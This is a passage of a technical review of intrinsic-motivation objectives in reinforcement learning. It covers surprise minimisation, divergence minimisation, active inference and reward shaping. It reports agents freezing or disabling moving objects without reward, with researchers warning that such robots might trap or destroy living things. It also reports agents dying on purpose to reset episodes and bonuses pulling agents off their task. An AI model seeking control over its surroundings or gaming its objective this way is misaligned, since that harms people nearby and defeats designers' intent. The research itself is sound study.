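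Another reply changes what the agent measures surprise against. In active inference, the approach to action that grew out of Friston's work, the designer can give the agent a fixed model of the inputs it ought to receive. If an animal's model assigns high probability to being fed, an empty room becomes more surprising as the animal gets hungrier. The animal leaves because of preferences the designer put into the model, and minimizing surprise would not have made it leave without them.

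Hafner and colleagues answer that an agent should match a target distribution, not merely seek its most probable inputs. This objective includes a reward for information, which keeps the agent from settling for a trivial solution such as the dark room. The agent would visit inputs in proportion to how well it can learn to understand them. Because it also seeks information, it no longer purely minimises surprise.

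Rhinehart and colleagues keep the aim of reducing uncertainty but apply it to the agent's beliefs about the whole environment, including the parts it can't see. An agent hiding in a dark room scores worse on this objective because it doesn't know what is happening next door. This avoids the dark-room objection, but it also gives the agent a reason to interfere with whatever is next door.

### Keeping order in unstable worlds

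SMiRL, developed by Berseth and colleagues, implements the simplest version of surprise minimisation. During each episode (one run of the game), it fits a probability model to the states the agent has seen so far. The reward for a new state is its log probability under that model, $r_t = \log p_\theta(s_t)$. In Tetris, the model records how often each square of the board has been full. A square that has been full in nine frames out of ten scores −0.15 bits if it is full in the next frame and −3.32 bits if it is empty. The policy receives the model's parameters as an input, so it can account for how the agent's history affects what will be surprising later.

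In Tetris, falling pieces change the board whatever the player does, and clearing rows is the way to keep it looking the same. The SMiRL agent learned to play a small version of the game almost perfectly, as well as an agent trained on the penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty stacked the pieces into more and more distinct patterns and played worse as training went on. In Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained the same way learned to brace itself against the ground as it slid towards a cliff and to stop at the edge. Novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off, because falling offered more variety than standing.

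An agent trained with SMiRL could also learn to accept surprise now to reduce it later. In one maze, enemies pursued the agent, and it had to search for doors that moved between episodes before it could reach a room the enemies could not enter. It learned to do this only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, because surprise minimisation alone had not explored enough to find the room. This weakens the idea that an agent minimising surprise will find the best refuge available. It also shows that the two supposedly opposite rewards can work together, with novelty measured over the agent's whole experience and surprise over a single episode.

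### Controlling what is out of sight

An agent can avoid seeing disorder by looking away only if its view is limited. Rhinehart and colleagues built a world with an empty room and a busy room to see which objectives would lead an agent to look away. In the larger version, five particles moved about the busy room, and the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch of a 15 × 15 area. The agent could permanently stop any particle by "tagging" it.

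The method, IC2, maintains a belief $q_t$ about the hidden state of the world and an average $\bar{q}$ of the beliefs it has held during the episode. Its reward is $-\mathrm{KL}[q_t \,\|\, \bar{q}]$, which is highest when the current belief matches the average. The agent can make this match last by keeping the world as it is. Because the agent has no reason to control objects that its world model does not represent, a separate policy gathers data for the model during training. This policy is rewarded for finding situations that the model predicts badly.

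SMiRL agents tended to hide from the moving particles, while agents rewarded for information about the current state found the particles and watched them without stopping them. IC2 agents sought the particles out and froze them. In Doom, they turned steadily and shot the monsters, again without being rewarded for it. An agent trained on a related reward shot the monsters it could see at the start, then kept its view predictable by looking left and right over the area it had just cleared.

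In a third world, the agent shared a room with a bouncing box. IC2 usually moved close to the box and froze it. An agent whose reward also included information gain tended to pin the box against a wall without freezing it, so it bounced back and forth at every step. The researchers suggest that this movement kept supplying information. Adding curiosity to a preference for order did not make the agent leave the box alone.

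These are small simulations, with three training runs per method and a special action for stopping things. Within them, the evidence for a drive towards control is direct, because the reward had no term for particles, boxes or monsters. In the two-room world, the drive would be satisfied once all five particles were still, but the real world always has more moving things, including people. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that a robot deployed without safeguards among living things might trap or destroy them. They allow one exception, where the agent estimates that cooperation would reduce its future uncertainty more, but this would protect people only as long as that estimate held.

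### The same objective in different worlds

Berseth and colleagues measured how much disorder an environment produces by itself. In Tetris, random play had an estimated state entropy of 17.1. SMiRL reduced this to 5.2, while RND raised it only to 18.6, so lowering entropy had a much larger effect than raising it. The Atari game Berzerk showed the opposite pattern, with an entropy of 180.0 under random play, 177.1 under SMiRL and 197.2 under RND. Berseth and colleagues found that most Atari games lack the clear gap seen in Tetris, so they expected SMiRL to do poorly on most of them. Assault was an exception, as lowering entropy there had a much larger effect than raising it.

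In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built one world to suit each objective. In a still maze, a surprise-maximising agent explored and found the goal, while a surprise-minimising agent stood in place, as the dark-room objection predicts. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-minimising agent caught them, because a caught butterfly stops moving, and the surprise-maximising agent avoided catching any. An observer who saw only the maze would therefore call the surprise-minimising agent passive, even though it hunts when surrounded by butterflies.

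Earlier attempts to combine the objectives switched between them at fixed intervals. Fickinger and colleagues set a surprise-minimising player against a surprise-maximising one, and Zhao and colleagues gave a single agent a set of skills for each. Hugessen and colleagues let the agent's results decide. Before each episode, a multi-armed bandit, which is a simple algorithm for learning which of several options pays best, chooses whether to reward high or low surprise. Afterwards it receives the score

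$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the states visited in the episode and $H_{\text{rand}}$ is the entropy under random action. If random action gives an entropy of 10, lowering it to 4 scores 0.6 and raising it to 12 scores only 0.2, so the bandit comes to favour lowering it.

The adaptive agent consistently found the goal in the maze, as the surprise maximiser did, and could imitate the surprise minimiser where disorder was high. It learned skilful behaviour in some benchmark games but not all. Its score rewards raising or lowering the world's disorder, which makes its objective closer to empowerment than to curiosity or surprise minimisation. The safety implications are mixed because the agent is less likely to sit idle in a room or in front of a television, and therefore more likely to find something to change.

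### When death does not end the episode

Whether these agents try to survive depends heavily on what happens after they die in training. An agent that expects a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, has an expected return of 100. If death ends the episode and the agent receives nothing afterwards, it loses all 100 by dying. If it restarts instead and needs 50 steps without reward to get back to where it was, its expected return is still 60.5, so it loses only 39.5. If every step brings a reward of −1, the expected return from continuing is −100, and an agent that can end the episode gains by doing so at once.

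Burda and colleagues wanted to study curiosity without this effect, and pointed out that a constant reward for being alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. In the large-scale study, they therefore removed the signal that an episode had ended, so that death was treated as an ordinary transition, followed by a restart. The agents still avoided dying, because restarting earned them little curiosity reward. It took them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, it replaced a complicated pattern of remaining bricks with the familiar full wall. If the game started somewhere new each time, the same reward would give them much less reason to stay alive.

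Treating death as a restart also makes an agent bolder. In the RND work, Burda and colleagues describe a player attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If death cuts off all future reward, the player may be too cautious to try. In their experiments without a game score, agents whose curiosity reward continued across deaths explored more rooms. The main agents combined this curiosity reward with a game score that stopped at death, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and collect it again.

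Those agents developed a habit that the paper calls "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen few of them. This behaviour was observed, not tested in a controlled experiment, and it may have arisen partly because dying lost the agent little. Still, it shows that a bonus meant to help with a task can keep guiding the agent after it has collected all the points it can reliably get.

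Surprise minimisation has the opposite difficulty. In Doom, SMiRL agents learned to die as soon as possible, because death returned them to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues prevented this by switching on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. The agent then learned to dodge fireballs even though they could not kill it, presumably because explosions made its view less predictable. In Tetris, agents tried to lose quickly by piling pieces into a single tower, until the researchers made the episode continue on a fresh board after each loss. The survival behaviour in both games thus depended on preventing agents from ending an episode by dying or losing. The humanoid experiments are better evidence for the objective itself, because their episodes had a fixed length and a fall could not cut them short. SMiRL still reduced falls at the cliff and on the pedestal, although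 it struggled on the treadmill.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect an agent's choices if all episodes have the same length, but it can reverse the choice between continuing and stopping if the agent can end an episode early. For continuous inputs, SMiRL's reward contains an arbitrary constant of this kind, because a log probability density depends on the units of measurement. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres lowers the reward by 4.6 nats per coordinate at every step. If the agent can end the episode early, that change of units could be enough to make it try to stop instead of trying to keep running.

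## How does divergence minimisation connect these objectives with reward?

SMiRL uses the log probability of an input as a reward. Conversely, a designer can turn a task reward into a probability distribution that assigns higher probability to better outcomes. A single formula can then include task reward, input entropy, empowerment and information gain.

Hafner and colleagues posted such a formula, the Action Perception Divergence, in September 2020 and last revised the paper in February 2022. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

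### From a reward to a target distribution

Suppose an agent can bring about any of three outcomes, with rewards of 2.77, 1.10 and 0. Raising $e$ to the power of each reward gives about 16, 3 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. In general,

$$\tau(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $x$ stands for the agent's inputs, $r(x)$ is their reward, and $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of the target distribution $\tau$ is the reward minus a constant, so $\tau$ ranks outcomes in the same order as the reward does.

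Millidge and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to use a target distribution $\tau(x)$. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of inputs that the agent's behaviour produces. Under an evidence objective, the agent maximises the average log probability of its inputs under the target, $\mathbb{E}_p[\ln \tau(x)]$. For the target above, this average equals expected reward minus a constant, so the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser. Under a divergence objective, the agent tries to make $p$ match $\tau$ by minimising the KL divergence between them.

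Some signs in the paper's printed equations are inconsistent, but the difference between the objectives follows from the definition of KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, \tau] = \mathbb{E}_p[\ln p(x) - \ln \tau(x)] = -\mathbb{E}_p[\ln \tau(x)] - H[x]$$

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the evidence objective plus the input entropy $H[x]$. The table shows the effect on the three outcomes and includes a third agent that maximises input entropy and ignores the target.

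| Agent | How often it takes each outcome | Average log target probability | Input entropy | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 100%, 0%, 0% | −0.223 | 0 nats | 0.223 nats |
| Divergence | 80%, 15%, 5% | −0.613 | 0.613 nats | 0 nats |
| Entropy only | 33%, 33%, 33% | −1.705 | 1.099 nats | 0.607 nats |

The evidence agent gets the full reward of 2.77 every time. The divergence agent averages 2.38, trading 0.39 of reward for 0.61 nats of entropy. It takes the worst outcome one time in twenty, even though the rewards of all three outcomes are already known and trying them provides no new information.

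An agent with the evidence objective has no preference against variety. If the target probabilities of three outcomes were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the agent would score the same by always taking the first outcome as by alternating between the first two. It settles on one outcome only when that outcome is better than all the others. Millidge and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they describe this objective as keeping the agent's possible futures as narrow as possible.

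The one numerical illustration uses a target with two peaks, made by adding two bell curves with different centres and widths. A distribution fitted under the evidence objective collapsed into a sharp spike at the target's highest point, while a distribution fitted under the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly. The illustration only fits curves, so it doesn't test whether an agent acting in an environment could achieve either result.

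They also suggest that divergence minimisation explains "probability matching", which psychologists have often observed in people. When one option wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, people tend to choose the second about a tenth of the time. They then win 82% of the time, compared with 90% if they always chose the first. A divergence objective produces this behaviour if the target is to choose each option in proportion to its chance of winning. If the target instead sets a 90% probability of winning, the agent matches it by always choosing the better option. The explanation therefore depends on an assumption about people's targets that the paper does not test.

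The paper's main conclusion is that information-seeking exploration requires a divergence objective. It argues from the split described in the previous section, where input entropy is information about latent variables plus noise. Adding input entropy to an objective therefore rewards information, which a pure evidence objective does not do. But an agent can seek information without being rewarded for it. Millidge and colleagues mention the Gittins index, which gives the reward-maximising strategy for certain problems of choosing among uncertain options. An agent following this strategy tries uncertain options because what it learns may increase its later reward.

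### Two ways back to expected reward

One way to recover ordinary reward maximisation is to make the target very sharp. Doubling every reward doesn't change which outcome is best for a reward maximiser, but it changes a divergence agent's target from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004. Tripling the rewards raises the best outcome's share to 0.993, and halving them lowers it to 0.59. As the rewards grow, they outweigh the entropy, and the divergence agent behaves more and more like the evidence agent. The scale of the rewards determines how much reward a divergence agent will give up for variety.

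The other way is to include the agent's own behaviour in the target. Write $p_\phi(x)$ for the distribution of inputs that the agent produces, where $\phi$ stands for everything about the agent that training can change. Hafner and colleagues call this distribution the controlled dynamics. If the target is $\tau_\phi(x) = e^{r(x)}\,p_\phi(x)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln p_\phi(x) - \ln \tau_\phi(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\ln p_\phi(x) - r(x) - \ln p_\phi(x)] = -\mathbb{E}[r(x)]$$

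The input entropy cancels, leaving only the expected reward. Hafner and colleagues point out that this simpler objective doesn't encourage the agent to seek rare inputs, which might limit its exploration.

This works only because the framework doesn't require the target's values to add up to one. Rescaling them to add up to one would make the target follow the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that always took the worst of the three outcomes would then have a target with all its probability on that outcome, and a divergence of zero. Expected reward therefore fits the framework's formula, but the agent is no longer trying to match a fixed distribution.

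KL-regularised control forms its target distribution by multiplying the exponentiated reward by the passive dynamics, a fixed distribution that describes what would happen without the agent's control. Suppose the three outcomes would occur with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 without control. Multiplying these by the exponentiated rewards of 16, 3 and 1 and rescaling gives a target of about 0.59, 0.11 and 0.30. The third outcome gets 30%, rather than the 5% it would get from reward alone, because it would usually have happened anyway.

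### Adding actions, skills and beliefs

Empowerment and information gain depend on how inputs relate to something else, so a target over inputs alone cannot express them. Hafner and colleagues therefore add a second set of variables, the latents $z$. Depending on the objective, these can be the agent's actions, its skills, its estimate of the current state or the parameters of its world model.

The actual distribution $p_\phi(x,z)$ describes how often each combination of inputs and latents occurs. The target distribution $\tau(x,z)$ expresses which combinations the agent prefers, and is also the model it uses to interpret its inputs. The agent reduces the divergence between them, $\mathrm{KL}[p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)]$, both through perception, which adjusts its beliefs to fit its inputs, and through action, which changes its future inputs to fit its beliefs.

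To split this joint divergence, write the actual distribution as $p_\phi(z)\,p_\phi(x \mid z)$ and the target as $\tau(x)\,\tau(z \mid x)$. Grouping the terms that concern inputs gives

$$\mathrm{KL}[p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p_\phi(x \mid z)\,\|\,\tau(x)]}_{\text{preference term}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ln \tau(z \mid x) - \ln p_\phi(z)]}_{\text{information term}}$$

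The preference term is small when the agent gets the inputs that the target favours. The information term measures how much better the target predicts the latents from the inputs than one could guess them without the inputs. Like the decoder's estimate of empowerment, it is a lower bound on the mutual information $I[x;z]$, and the bound is exact when $\tau(z \mid x)$ equals the actual conditional distribution $p_\phi(z \mid x)$.

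Hafner and colleagues divide the information term further into a part for past inputs and a part for future inputs. Past inputs are fixed, so the agent can improve the first part only by forming better representations of them. It can improve the second part by acting to get informative inputs. They conclude that every representation an agent learns should come with a matching reward for exploration. Without that reward, an agent could learn well from past data but would have no incentive to collect informative new data.

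### One formula, several objectives

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards an agent for keeping its actions as random as its task allows. Divergence minimisation yields this objective when the latents are the actions $a$ and the target is built from the exponentiated reward, the environment's dynamics and a fixed distribution over actions, $\tau(a)$. The dynamics appear in both the actual and target distributions, so they cancel. The agent then maximises its reward minus the KL divergence between its policy and $\tau(a)$. If $\tau(a)$ is uniform, this amounts to maximising reward plus action entropy, the objective of the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm.

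Action entropy rewards variety in what the agent does, whatever the result. In the earlier example, pressing four buttons equally often gives 2 bits of action entropy, even if both lamps are unplugged. Millidge and colleagues therefore class this method with the evidence objectives. They argue that its exploration is purely random, which is too slow when there are many possible actions and rewards are rare.

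Empowerment also uses actions as latents, but its target contains a reverse predictor of actions from inputs, $\tau(a \mid x)$, like the decoder that Mohamed and Rezende trained. The usual version covers a fixed number of future steps, and Hafner and colleagues extend it to the whole sequence of future inputs. In both versions, the information term measures realised rather than potential empowerment.

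In skill discovery, the latents are the skill codes, and the reverse predictor infers them from the inputs. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that divide behaviour into skills, describes two well-known versions. Variational Intrinsic Control identifies a skill from its final state, while DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") uses all the states visited along the way. In the framework, they differ only in which inputs the predictor receives. Hafner and colleagues suggest that an agent should also seek out places where many of its skills work.

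Information gain comes from taking the agent's beliefs as the latents. If $w$ stands for the parameters of its world model, and $x_<$ for the inputs so far, the information term for future inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln \tau(w \mid x) - \ln p_\phi(w \mid x_<)]$$

Information gain compares the agent's belief about latent variables after new inputs with its belief before them. If the agent thinks a switch is equally likely to work or to be broken, testing it can provide 1 bit of information, and testing it again provides none. Using model parameters as the latent variables leads the agent to investigate the rules of its environment. Using the current state leads it to look for things it can't see, for example by opening a door.

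| Latents | What the target contains | What it adds to the objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exponentiated reward | Reward and input entropy |
| Actions | Exponentiated reward, environment dynamics and a fixed distribution over actions | Reward and action entropy |
| Actions | A predictor of actions from inputs | Empowerment |
| Skills | A predictor of skills from inputs | Skill discovery |
| Current state or model parameters | A model that explains and predicts inputs | Information gain |

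A designer can multiply any of these targets by an exponentiated reward, which adds the task reward to the objective.

### Why a factorised target gives no empowerment

A factorised target treats inputs and latents as unrelated, so $\tau(x,z) = \tau(x)\,\tau(z)$. The joint divergence then becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}[p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x)\,\tau(z)] = \mathrm{KL}[p_\phi(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)] + \mathrm{KL}[p_\phi(z)\,\|\,\tau(z)] + I[x;z]$$

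Mutual information appears here with a plus sign, so it increases the divergence. If the latents are actions, any visible influence they have on the inputs makes the agent's score worse. Hafner and colleagues write in a poster that an agent minimises mutual information under a factorised target like this one, but maximises it under an "expressive" target, which represents how inputs and latents depend on each other.

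In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, only part of the target is factorised. The environment's dynamics connect actions with later inputs, but this connection cancels because it is the same in the actual and target distributions. The objective therefore neither penalises nor rewards influence on later inputs in itself. It does penalise the agent for letting its actions depend on its inputs, because that moves its policy away from the fixed distribution $\tau(a)$.

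The button-and-lamp example shows when an expressive target rewards influence. Suppose again that there are two buttons for each lamp and the agent presses all four equally often, and that the target favours both lamps equally. The agent can also disconnect the buttons, after which one lamp lights at random.

| Target | Joint divergence with buttons connected | Joint divergence with buttons disconnected |
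|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Expressive, with a predictor fixed to the original wiring | 0 bits | Infinite |
| Expressive, with a predictor that relearns perfectly | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With a factorised target, the agent does best by disconnecting its buttons. With the fixed predictor, it must keep them connected, because disconnecting them would produce button and lamp combinations that have zero probability under the target. With a predictor that relearns, it has no reason to prefer either arrangement.

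This last result seems to conflict with the claim that expressive targets make agents maximise mutual information. With the buttons connected, the information term is indeed 1 bit. But the preference term is also 1 bit, because each button always lights the same lamp while the target favours both lamps equally. The terms cancel. An identity that Millidge and colleagues derive shows that this happens in general:

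$$\mathrm{KL}[p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)] = \mathrm{KL}[p_\phi(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)] + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}[p_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,\tau(z \mid x)]$$

Mutual information no longer appears in the expression. If the predictor is perfect, the last term is zero, and only the match between actual and preferred inputs remains. If the agent also has no preference among inputs, it maximises input entropy, and a randomly flickering lamp is as good as one it controls. In a deterministic world, an agent that chooses its actions in advance can get variety only through those actions, so input entropy and influence are equivalent, but they can differ greatly in a noisy world.

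An agent trained on the information term alone would keep the buttons connected, because doing so earns it 1 bit instead of none. An agent trained on the whole divergence would do the same if that term had enough extra weight. The empowerment and skill-discovery methods that the framework covers typically use the information term on its own as a reward. The derivation shows how such a reward fits into a divergence, but not that minimising the whole divergence would make an agent seek influence.

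The framework's generality also limits what it can predict. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that it can describe any system that has settled into stable behaviour, by taking the system's actual distribution as its target. An idle robot and a busy one would then both have a divergence of zero, so predicting what either will do requires independent knowledge of its target. The choice of KL divergence is also an assumption, since other measures of the difference between distributions would lead to different objectives.

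### How active inference differs

Active inference also represents preferences as a probability distribution over inputs. It chooses plans that minimise a quantity called expected free energy, $G$. If the agent's beliefs follow correctly from its model, the forms given in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) and *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) are equal:

$$G = -\mathbb{E}[\ln \tau(x)] - I[x;z] = \mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,\tau(x)] + H[x \mid z]$$

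The latents $z$ are now the hidden states of the world. In the left-hand form, the agent seeks preferred inputs and information about those states. In the right-hand form, it tries to match the target while avoiding "ambiguity", $H[x \mid z]$, which is the noise component of input entropy. An evidence objective thus rewards only preferred inputs. Active inference adds a reward for information, and a divergence objective adds rewards for both information and noise.

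Hafner and colleagues draw the contrast more starkly, writing that active inference seeks the inputs most probable under the agent's model, while divergence minimisation tries to receive inputs in the proportions the model gives. They attribute the whole difference to input entropy. However, their expression for expected free energy reduces to the evidence objective when the agent's beliefs are exact, so it lacks the reward for information in the formula above. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, develops a similar single divergence for perception and action. He finds that it differs from a free-energy quantity by an entropy term, but says that active inference researchers have not used that quantity.

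The difference matters when an agent chooses between a quiet room and a busy one. The quiet room always gives the same view, which has a target probability of 0.4. The busy room gives one of six views at random, each with a target probability of 0.1.

| Objective (lower is better) | Quiet room | Busy room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, as average negative log target probability | 0.92 | 2.30 | Quiet |
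| Divergence | 0.92 | 0.51 | Busy |
| Expected free energy, if the six views are noise | 0.92 | 2.30 | Quiet |
| Expected free energy, if each view reveals a different hidden state | 0.92 | 0.51 | Busy |

The quiet room contains the most probable view, but the busy room's views together hold 60% of the target's probability. A divergence agent that could divide its time would spend 40% of it in the quiet room and 60% in the busy one. An active-inference agent goes to the quiet room if its model treats the changing views as noise, and to the busy room if its model treats them as evidence about something it has yet to learn. Hafner and colleagues' description is therefore accurate when the variation is noise or when the agent has nothing left to learn.

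*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) treats ambiguity as an extra term in expected free energy, needed when the world is partly hidden. When the agent can observe the state of the world directly, there is no ambiguity and expected free energy is the divergence between predicted and preferred states, so active inference also matches a distribution.

Active inference and divergence minimisation also differ in practice. Hafner and colleagues note that active inference typically calculates the expected free energy of every available action sequence and turns the results into probabilities for choosing among them. Four possible actions at each of ten steps give more than a million sequences. In active inference, the reward for information affects only the agent's choice of actions, while in divergence minimisation it also shapes the agent's representations so that they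 can support later exploration.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, connects the objectives differently, treating both empowerment and expected free energy without preferences as ways of seeking variety under a constraint. The two are closely related because expected free energy without preferences rewards only information about hidden states, while empowerment rewards information about the agent's own actions. Kiefer extends this account to the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent maximises the variety of its future actions and states without any task reward. Food and safety are then valuable because they let the agent keep exploring, and death is bad because it ends all variety. Kiefer argues that such agents can appear goal-directed only because the principle implicitly contains a survival instinct.

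## Does an intrinsic bonus change what an agent trained on reward pursues?

Designers usually add an intrinsic objective to a task reward as a bonus, multiplied by a weight $w$, and seldom train an agent on the intrinsic objective alone. The bonus helps the agent find task reward it would otherwise rarely find. The bonus's effect on what the agent ends up doing depends largely on whether the agent still receives it after learning the task.

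### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that persist

Suppose an agent earns 1 point of task reward for each step it spends in a workshop. The workshop's only door leads to the hall from the earlier example, and one of the hall's seven exits now leads back. In the workshop the agent can stay or go through the door, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. In the hall its one-step empowerment is 3 bits, but it earns no task reward.

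With empowerment as the bonus, a step in the workshop is worth $1 + w$ and a step in the hall is worth $3w$. The agent does better in the hall whenever $w$ is above 0.5, no matter how long it trains. Input entropy also persists as a bonus, since an agent can keep receiving it in a world it already knows.

A bonus based on visit counts, by contrast, fades with repeated visits. A common version gives $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th visit to a place, or 1 for the first visit, 0.1 for the hundredth and 0.01 for the ten-thousandth. Even with a weight of 5, the hall's bonus exceeds the workshop's task reward for only 24 visits. Information gain about a learnable world also fades. But if a designer resets the visit counts at the start of every episode, the count-based bonus persists.

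*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* shows a persistent bonus conflicting with a task. In its grid world, the goal was in the lower left, while empowerment was highest in the upper right. As the researchers shifted weight from reward to empowerment, the most valuable states moved away from the goal.

The researchers also trained simulated robots, with ten runs per method. One version learned reward and empowerment together, and another added a separately learned empowerment signal to the reward. Both learned faster at first than standard algorithms on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, the first version sped up early learning for a four-legged robot, and the second did so for a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Neither consistently beat soft actor-critic by the end of training. The researchers suggest that the two signals partly conflict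 because some tasks give high reward in states with low empowerment. They propose changing the relative weights of reward and empowerment during training.

Designers can also lower $w$ until the unwanted behaviour stops. In the workshop any weight below 0.5 is low enough, but finding that threshold requires knowing how much task reward and empowerment each room offers. A lower weight may also make the bonus less useful for exploration.

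### Paying only for changes

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that leaves the optimal policy unchanged at any weight. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent only for moving between potentials:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If empowerment is the potential and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, moving from the workshop to the hall gives a bonus of $0.9 \times 3 - 1 = 1.7$. Each later step of waiting in the hall gives −0.3, which adds up to −2.7 after discounting, so the total is −1. Staying in the workshop gives −0.1 at every step, which also adds up to −1 after discounting. The totals match because the potential added when the agent arrives in a state is subtracted at the next step. Only the starting state's potential remains, and no action can change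 it.

| Training signal, with a weight of 1 | Stay in the workshop | Go to the hall and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 10 | 1 |
| Task reward plus empowerment at every step | 20 | 29 |
| Task reward plus empowerment as a potential | 9 | 0 |

Adding empowerment to the reward at every step makes the agent abandon its task. If empowerment is instead used as a potential, so that the bonus depends on how empowerment changes between steps, the gap between the two choices stays at exactly 9 points. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will preserve the optimal policy.

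Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as starting with different Q-values. An empowerment potential therefore works like an initial guess that states with many options are valuable, and experience can correct that guess. The equivalence doesn't extend to potentials that change over time, such as an empowerment estimate that improves during training.

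The cancellation can also fail when episodes end. An agent that finishes in the hall after ten steps has a leftover potential of $0.9^{10} \times 3 = 1.05$, while one that finishes in the workshop has 0.35. The standard fix is to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, which removes the advantage of finishing in the hall.

Most intrinsic bonuses don't have this form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) warns that visit counts, prediction error, random network distillation and empowerment can all change which policies are optimal. The paper's method lets the agent collect almost any bonus during an episode, then subtracts it all at the last step. In two small test environments, this stopped agents from settling on a worse policy.

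The penalty that cancels the bonus has to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 received a thousand steps before the end takes a penalty of about 23,000 to cancel. That may be one reason the method does badly in long games. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested it in Montezuma's Revenge along with two other methods that preserve the optimal policy, and none beat the ordinary RND bonus.

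Their own method did. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would change which actions are best for the task, so the agent can keep receiving it indefinitely. The mathematical guarantee assumes exact values for those actions, but in practice the agent has only estimates.

### Why variety is not a fixed reward

Some intrinsic objectives can't be written as a fixed reward. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms and stays there until the episode ends. The table compares the entropy of its choices with its average reward under two fixed reward schemes.

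| Share of episodes in rooms A and B | Entropy | Both rooms pay 1 | A pays 2, B pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 1 | 1.9 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 bits | 1 | 2 |

If one of the two rooms gives more reward, the agent should always choose it. If both give the same reward, every way of splitting its choices between them is equally good. No pair of rewards makes the equal split the only optimum, because average reward changes linearly with the split, while entropy is highest when the split is equal.

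Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* for a broad class of objectives that depend on how often an agent visits each state. Any fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas maximising entropy can require randomness. They solve this with a game in which one player is an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent and the other keeps changing the agent's rewards. When the agent has favoured room A, the other player raises the reward for room B. Averaged over many rounds, the agent's behaviour approaches the equal split. Matching a target distribution, as Hafner and colleagues propose, also generally requires rewards that change, except where the target cancels the entropy term.

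An entropy bonus gives the agent a kind of goal that no fixed task reward could. It also rewards rarely visited states more, so keeping the agent out of a room most of the time makes getting in more rewarding. Potential empowerment, however, depends only on the state and the environment, so a designer can add it as a fixed reward for each state.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask more generally which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the current step. In a task like one of their counterexamples, a robot passes two junctions and must turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. The two acceptable routes together use the same four turns as the two unacceptable ones, so if both acceptable routes earn the highest possible total reward, both unacceptable routes must earn it too.

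The limit disappears if the reward can depend on the first turn, but Abel and colleagues assume it cannot. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that another of their counterexamples relies on policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Still, when Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in environments with a handful of states, in nearly every setting they found some that no reward meeting their assumption could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or determines that none exists.

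### Preparing for an unknown reward

Learning a variety of skills may prepare an agent for a task it doesn't yet know. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proves a version of this claim in which an adversary chooses the reward that is hardest for the agent to adapt to. The difficulty is the reward the agent misses plus the KL divergence between its new and starting behaviour.

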